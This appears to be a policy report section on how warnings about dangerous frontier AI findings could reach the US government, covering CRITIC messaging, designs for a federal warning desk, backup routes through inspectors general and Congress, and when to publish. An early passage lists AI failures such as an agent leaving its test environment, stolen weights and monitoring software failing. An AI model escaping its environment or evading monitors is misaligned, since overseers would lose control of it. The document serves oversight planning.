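The nuclear system depends on things that AI mostly lacks. A reactor's designers calculate safe limits for temperature, pressure and coolant, and the licence turns many of them into rules, so control-room staff usually know when the plant has crossed one. Reactor operators hold personal licences, which they can lose. The NRC's engineers have studied the same few designs for decades. AI companies release new models every few months, their engineers need no licence, and CAISI has a small budget and no power to demand anything.

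Some AI failures are nevertheless easy to define, such as when somebody copies a model's weights, an agent leaves its test environment, or the software that monitors a model stops working. Graded deadlines of a few hours and a telephone number that someone always answers would suit these events. The data links are also worth copying. During an emergency, a lab could open its logs to government experts so that they don't have to rely on the company's summary.

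Eisenhower's officials could not list the next crisis in advance. They defined critical information by who needed to know it and how quickly, so the definition could cover events that nobody had foreseen. New and dangerous AI abilities are also hard to list in advance. A similar definition for AI might cover any finding that could require a decision from the President within days, so a tester would not have to match the finding to a category first.

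That reply is persuasive, but it makes the task sound easier than it was. From the beginning, field officers had a list of categories as well as the general definition, and they had years of practice in recognising hostile moves by foreign governments. In 1969 everyone at the listening post knew what an attack on an aircraft was, but they still took almost an hour to decide that one had happened. A tester who sees a model speed up its own development has no such experience. The general rule would therefore have to come with examples, training and the instruction to send when in doubt.

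Aviation's reporting system would help labs learn from each other's near-misses, but two of its protections, anonymity and immunity, would be weaker in AI. Removing names protects pilots because thousands of aircraft fly every day. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report about an unreleased model's unusual behaviour might identify the company, and perhaps the team, even with names removed. Immunity protects pilots from the FAA, but a lab employee is more likely to fear being dismissed by their employer, which a regulator's promise cannot prevent.

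Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the reporting clock already starts at "reasonable belief", as it will under the cyber rule. But the cyber rule's history suggests that Congress may struggle to create an AI warning system quickly. The arguments over who must report cyber incidents and what counts as one have already lasted longer than most AI models stay in use.

CRITIC already exists, so the government could extend it much sooner. Today the San Francisco tester could not send a CRITIC message, and neither could CAISSI's staff, because the Commerce Department is outside the intelligence community. An NSA officer who heard about the discovery could, although the directive's definition and examples concentrate on foreign actors and attacks. The Director of National Intelligence could add an example involving a dangerous AI model and agree on a way for CAISSI's staff to start a message.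 The second change has a precedent, since in 1979 any US government official could initiate a CRITIC through the NSA, according to the CIA's *Handling of Critical (CRITIC) Information* (1979).

CAISSI's staff would need secure equipment and some practice, and their first messages might be too long or too alarmed, as some were in 1958. The tester would still have to get the news to CAISSI, a step CRITIC doesn't cover.

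## Should there be one federal desk for warnings or several routes?

The United States would probably do best with one well-known office for AI warnings, as long as every serious report also went to a second office with a different boss. Senders would also need a lawful way to bypass the first office if nobody there acted. In 2026 the country instead had many possible recipients. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June guide for people considering government jobs, listed the agencies involved. The Treasury was to run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". CISA, the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence had related work. The Treasury had barely been involved in AI policy six months earlier, and by October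 the SI Force had taken the lead, so an engineer who knew whom to call in June might need a different contact now.

### Four designs for a federal desk

The first design is a coordinator that receives reports and passes them on. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a Biden-era memo from the Federation of American Scientists, would give this job to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. Companies would have to report dangerous abilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In the San Francisco example, BIS staff would sort the company's report and send it to a working group on biological weapons, led by an agency that Congress had chosen in advance. The group would check the result and plan a response. If hundreds or thousands of people could die, the President and the National Security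 Council would take over coordination.

A finding that fitted none of the working groups would go to the testing centre until somebody found a more suitable recipient, so a staffer would always have somewhere to send it. The memo puts the cost at $8 million a year for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 each.

BIS was a natural host for the desk while President Biden's order required companies to report to it. It has looked less suitable since June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with BIS's support. A company may hesitate to report a problem to an office that could help shut down its product. FAS lists the testing centre as an alternative host, partly because it belongs to an agency that does not regulate companies. As a last resort, the reports could go to a non-governmental organisation such as MITRE, which runs research centres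 for the government.

The preparedness office that Wasil and colleagues propose would put fewer people between a company and the President. Its staff would talk to AI companies regularly, so they might hear about the San Francisco discovery before anyone filed a report. They would then alert the President's advisers directly and follow a plan written for that kind of danger. The plan would include a flowchart and telephone numbers for officials, AI companies and suppliers of computing power. The proposed office is modeled on the White House office that prepares for pandemics. Staff that close to the President can reach him quickly, but he can also dismiss them easily.

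Rosen and Covino would build on two existing offices. The testing centre would collect what companies and evaluators report, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) would combine it with classified intelligence. The San Francisco company would tell CAISSI, and ODNI's analysts could then check whether any hostile group was seeking this kind of help and warn the agencies that would have to defend against an attack. ODNI would also send threat information to industry and to the chief AI officers of federal agencies.

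This "fusion point" would suit the current arrangement, since the Director already chairs the SI Force. But ODNI has had an unsettled year. In June, after reports of possible cuts, two senior Democrats warned its acting director against lasting staff changes (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting intelligence chief against major workforce changes*). ODNI also depends on other agencies to send it the intelligence it combines, and former officials and outside experts have warned that disruptions to sharing could leave policymakers with an incomplete picture of threats (The Jerusalem Post, *US intelligence sharing on Iran, global threats slowing down under Donald Trump*).

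Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre where companies and intelligence agencies would share secrets with each other. Company employees with security clearances would work with analysts from agencies such as the NSA and the CIA. If the San Francisco company reported its finding there, the centre might reply that a known group had been trying the same technique, something the testers could not have learned otherwise. Their colleagues without clearances would get a version that left out the most secret details. The centre would begin with biological risks.

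Companies would share suspicious behaviour by users and findings about dangerous AI abilities, but not proprietary information or logs that identified users. Firewalls would stop agencies from using the information to punish the companies. Sharing weapons-related findings can break export control law, so a lab's lawyers may think it safer not to report them. The centre could also help with this problem, although fixing it might take legislation.

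A strict firewall could hinder officials in an emergency, when they might have to order a company to stop because of what it had just told them. They would need an exception for imminent danger, which would make companies trust the firewall a little less. The centre would also take time to staff, since its company members would need security clearances. Hersman leaves open where the centre would sit and wants it to fill a gap, not replace other channels.

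| Design | First recipient | Powers | Access to secrets | Likely appeal to companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coordinator** | An office in BIS | Companies would have to report to it; other agencies would act | Companies' test results | Low since June, because BIS enforces export controls |
| **Preparedness office** | AI and security experts who can alert the President | Plans and coordinates; no stated power over companies | Not established | Mixed: quick access to the President's advisers, but close to politics |
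| **ODNI with CAISSI** | CAISSI for companies; ODNI for intelligence | None over companies; the Director can brief the President | Classified intelligence and voluntary company reports | Fairly good, because CAISSI is not a regulator |
| **Threat fusion centre** | A joint centre, home undecided | None over companies | Classified information in both directions | Best on paper, with firewalls and a share in running it |

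CNAS proposes a variation in which the testing centre would lead the government's work on AI risks. The National Security Council and the White House science office would jointly run a working group on AI and national security, which would report regularly to Congress.

### The case for one desk

A single federal desk would spare a tester who finds something alarming at night from having to work out which department is responsible. It would also need fewer experts than several desks would, and the government already struggles to hire them. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and illness, so a desk with two experts always on duty would need about nine people. If six agencies each ran such a desk, they would need more than 50.

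One desk could also connect reports that look harmless separately. For example, a lab might notice odd traffic on its network, the NSA might intercept a foreign official boasting about a new model, and CAISI might find that a foreign model makes the same unusual mistakes as the lab's unreleased one. Each report alone might wait a week for attention, but somebody who saw all three together would suspect that the lab's model had been stolen.

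### The case against

With only one desk, a budget lapse or an incompetent manager can stop every warning. Both are plausible, since a funding lapse delayed CISA's reporting rule this year and the testing centre has lost two directors since April. A single political appointee could also suppress a report that embarrassed the White House or a friendly company.

The desk would be an attractive target for spies, because its files would describe the most dangerous findings and weakest safeguards of every major lab. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from its personnel agency, which also kept sensitive records in one place. An AI desk could limit the damage from a breach by keeping only short notices and leaving the detailed evidence with the companies until an investigator needed it. But the desk would then be less useful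 for connecting pieces of evidence, and it would rely on companies to preserve their records.

### Would a second route help?

About 33% of warnings get through the chain of five intermediaries described earlier. If a sender uses two such routes and their failures are independent, both fail about 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67 ≈ 0.45), so the warning arrives about 55% of the time. A third route raises the figure to about 70% and a fourth to about 80%. But a single route with only two intermediaries, each of whom passes on 90% of warnings, delivers 81%, so shortening one bad route can help as much as adding three more.

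The 55% also assumes that the routes have nothing in common. If both end with the same White House aide, who passes on 80% of warnings and judges each one the same way whichever route it took, the combined figure falls only slightly, to about 52%. However, adding more routes could never raise it above 80%.

Shared incentives can do more harm. Suppose half of all warnings would embarrass the administration and neither route carries those, while each carries 66% of the rest. Each route still delivers 33% of all warnings, but together they deliver only 44%.

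The best second recipient is therefore someone with a different boss. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, so the chairs of the intelligence committees will have little reason to protect a Republican White House. They may have some reason to exaggerate a warning that embarrasses it, but exaggeration is easier to correct than a withheld warning because officials can check a warning they have received.

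An AI desk could immediately copy each serious report to a second office, as happens with CRITIC messages, so the sender would need only one address. The desk could give both copies the same reference number so that officials are less likely to mistake one finding for two. Such a mistake could have happened in June, when at least five other companies called officials around the time of Amazon's warning. A report sent to two offices is more likely to leak, so the second office might receive only the one-page version.

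### What can a sender do if nobody acts?

Before trying another route, the sender has to know that nobody is acting on the warning. A desk could confirm receipt within an hour, name the official responsible and say when to expect an answer. If no answer came by then, the sender would know to try someone else. The other routes available depend largely on who employs the sender.

Intelligence employees have a formal route to Congress, the "urgent concern" procedure. It runs through the inspector general of the intelligence community, who investigates misconduct and failures. People on loan to an intelligence agency and employees of its contractors can use it too. According to the statute, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§3033 Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, it works like this:

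1. The employee submits the concern to the inspector general and confirms that they intend to report it to Congress.
2. Within 14 days of that confirmation, the inspector general decides whether the concern appears credible, then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence.
3. The Director has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the Director and obtain instructions for doing so securely.

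If an NSA officer started the process on Monday 7 December, the committees might not receive the concern until Monday 28 December. (The *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* on ODNI's public website gives an older rule, under which the 14 days start when the complaint arrives.) But once the officer has submitted the concern, they may tell any member of either committee that it exists and when they submitted it. A member who hears this on the first day could start asking questions then.

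The definition of an urgent concern may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. An urgent concern must involve a serious problem with a federal intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress or a reprisal. In 2019 the Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* concluded that a complaint about the President's telephone call with a foreign leader did not qualify, so the Director did not have to forward it. A private company's AI model is not an intelligence activity either. The officer could report that the NSA had mishandled a warning about the model, but perhaps not the danger itself. However, the current statute gives the inspector general sole authority within the executive branch to decide what qualifies, and the inspector general could read the definition broadly.

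CAISSI's staff cannot use the procedure unless they are on loan to an intelligence agency. Lab employees might qualify if their company is an intelligence contractor, but they would face the same problem with the definition.

Which agency hosts a federal desk also affects the backup routes for warnings. Anyone may complain to the intelligence community's inspector general about mismanagement in an activity that the Director of National Intelligence is responsible for. If ODNI ran the desk and ignored the San Francisco report, the tester could complain to the inspector general. But the statute's ban on reprisals would not protect the tester, because it covers only complaints from intelligence employees.

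### A complaint that took more than eight months

In May 2025 someone used the urgent concern procedure to accuse Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, of withholding classified information for political reasons. The inspector general's office gave the complaint to the "Gang of Eight", the senior members of Congress who receive the most sensitive intelligence, on 2 February 2026, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026).

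The Associated Press reported that the watchdog who first reviewed the allegation thought it did not appear credible. In that case, the law let the employee approach the committees directly, but only with security instructions from Gabbard, the subject of the complaint. The law sets no deadline for giving them. According to Senator Mark Warner's office, Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her the instructions were outstanding, and the complainant still did not have them on 24 February. Gabbard gave final approval on 30 January for the inspector general to send the complaint, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

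Klepper (2026), in *Attorney says Gabbard is holding up a complaint about her actions*, reported that the complainant's lawyer accused Gabbard of holding up the complaint and that her office denied it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, argues in *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* that a series of front-page articles forced the inspector general to share the complaint.

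Officials might move faster if lives were at stake. But the case shows that the backup route can depend on the same person whose inaction made it necessary, which would be a problem in an emergency. Congress could fix this by letting the inspector general give the security instructions and requiring them within a day when a threat is imminent.

### Other inspectors general

Federal law also lets intelligence employees take an urgent concern to their own department's inspector general. The NSA officer could therefore try the Defense Department's inspector general. CAISSI's staff could complain to the Commerce Department's inspector general, though an ordinary complaint has no 21-day timetable.

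Inspectors general can find out why an agency ignored a warning, but they cannot order a lab to stop using a model. They are also less independent of the White House than they used to be. President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, and his administration froze funding for their joint council (Newhouse (2026), *Who watches the watchdogs?*). Critics from both parties had feared that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowers (Newhouse (2025), *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*). An inspector general who fears being fired may have the same incentives as the officials who ignored the warning.

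### Congress, the states, allies and the press

Anyone can call a member of Congress, so the San Francisco tester could reach a committee's staff the same day. But SB 53 might not protect the tester for doing so, because it covers certain employees who warn "a federal authority", and a congressional committee may not count as one. The committees can question the Director in a closed session and demand documents, but they can't give orders to a company. In an emergency, their most useful power may be to call the National Security Adviser and ask what the White House has done.

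A state has closer contact with the companies in its territory. The tester could warn California's Attorney General, who answers to voters, not the President, and the governor could call the White House. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an urgent order, sometimes within a day or two. But if the company has broken no law, the state may only be able to pass the warning on.

Allied governments are most useful when their own evaluators have seen the danger. Ministers in London could then warn Washington, perhaps within two days. American employees who tried to warn London would take a much greater risk, because the details might be classified or subject to export controls. Hersman favours links between national bodies over a joint body, which would take too long to negotiate.

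A journalist can publish a warning within hours, though a careful one will want time to check it. Most federal employees outside the intelligence agencies have some protection if they tell the press about a danger to public safety, provided the information is not classified and no statute forbids its release. In 2003 an air marshal, Robert MacLean, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off some long flights despite a hijacking alert. The government quickly dropped the plan, but it later fired him, and the Supreme Court did not rule in his favour until 2015.

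| Backup | Who may lawfully use it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgent concern procedure** | Intelligence employees, people on loan to the agencies, and contractors' employees | Up to 21 days to reach Congress on paper; more than eight months in the Gabbard case |
| **Inspectors general, ordinary complaint** | Federal employees; often members of the public too | No fixed deadline for action |
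| **Intelligence committees** | Intelligence employees through the procedure above; others with information they are free to share | A call the same day; days or weeks for a hearing |
| **California's Attorney General** | Lab employees, with protection that depends on their job and what they report | A report the same day; no deadline for action |
| **Allied governments** | Their own evaluators; American officials within the rules on sharing secrets | Perhaps two days |
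| **The press** | People with information they are free to disclose, though few private employees have protection | Hours or days |

### When should a warning become public?

Publishing a dangerous finding can help someone use it, but officials can ignore a warning that stays secret. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that the government may want to stay vague about a new ability while it prepares. But it sees strong reasons to disclose even fairly sensitive information, because people outside government could then respond and other countries would have less cause for mistrust. It suggests that CAISI or BIS could receive the most sensitive reports and decide who should see them.

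Software researchers, who have long faced the same choice, usually tell a product's maker about a flaw privately and often set a date, commonly 90 days away, when they will publish it. The deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry, and users can install the fix before attackers learn the details. FAS drew on this practice for its early warning system, but it works less well for biological weapons. No software update can protect people from a pathogen, so instructions for making a weapon may still be dangerous when the deadline expires.

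If other companies' models will have the same dangerous ability in six months, keeping it secret delays the danger by six months at most. The delay helps only if somebody uses it to build defences, so officials who ask a lab to keep quiet should set a date for reviewing the request and say what they will do in the meantime.

A sender whom officials have ignored may be able to say so publicly without revealing the finding. The San Francisco tester could say that the government received a grave warning on 7 December and had not replied a week later. That would give a journalist or a senator a date to ask about and tell a terrorist almost nothing. Naming the type of weapon would reveal more, and the tester should never publish the method.

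Such a vague statement could cause a panic, as the encryption announcement did in December, unless independent experts had seen the evidence and could explain how serious the danger was. The tester should also try warning a second official before speaking publicly, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether officials have ignored a danger or are secretly working on it.
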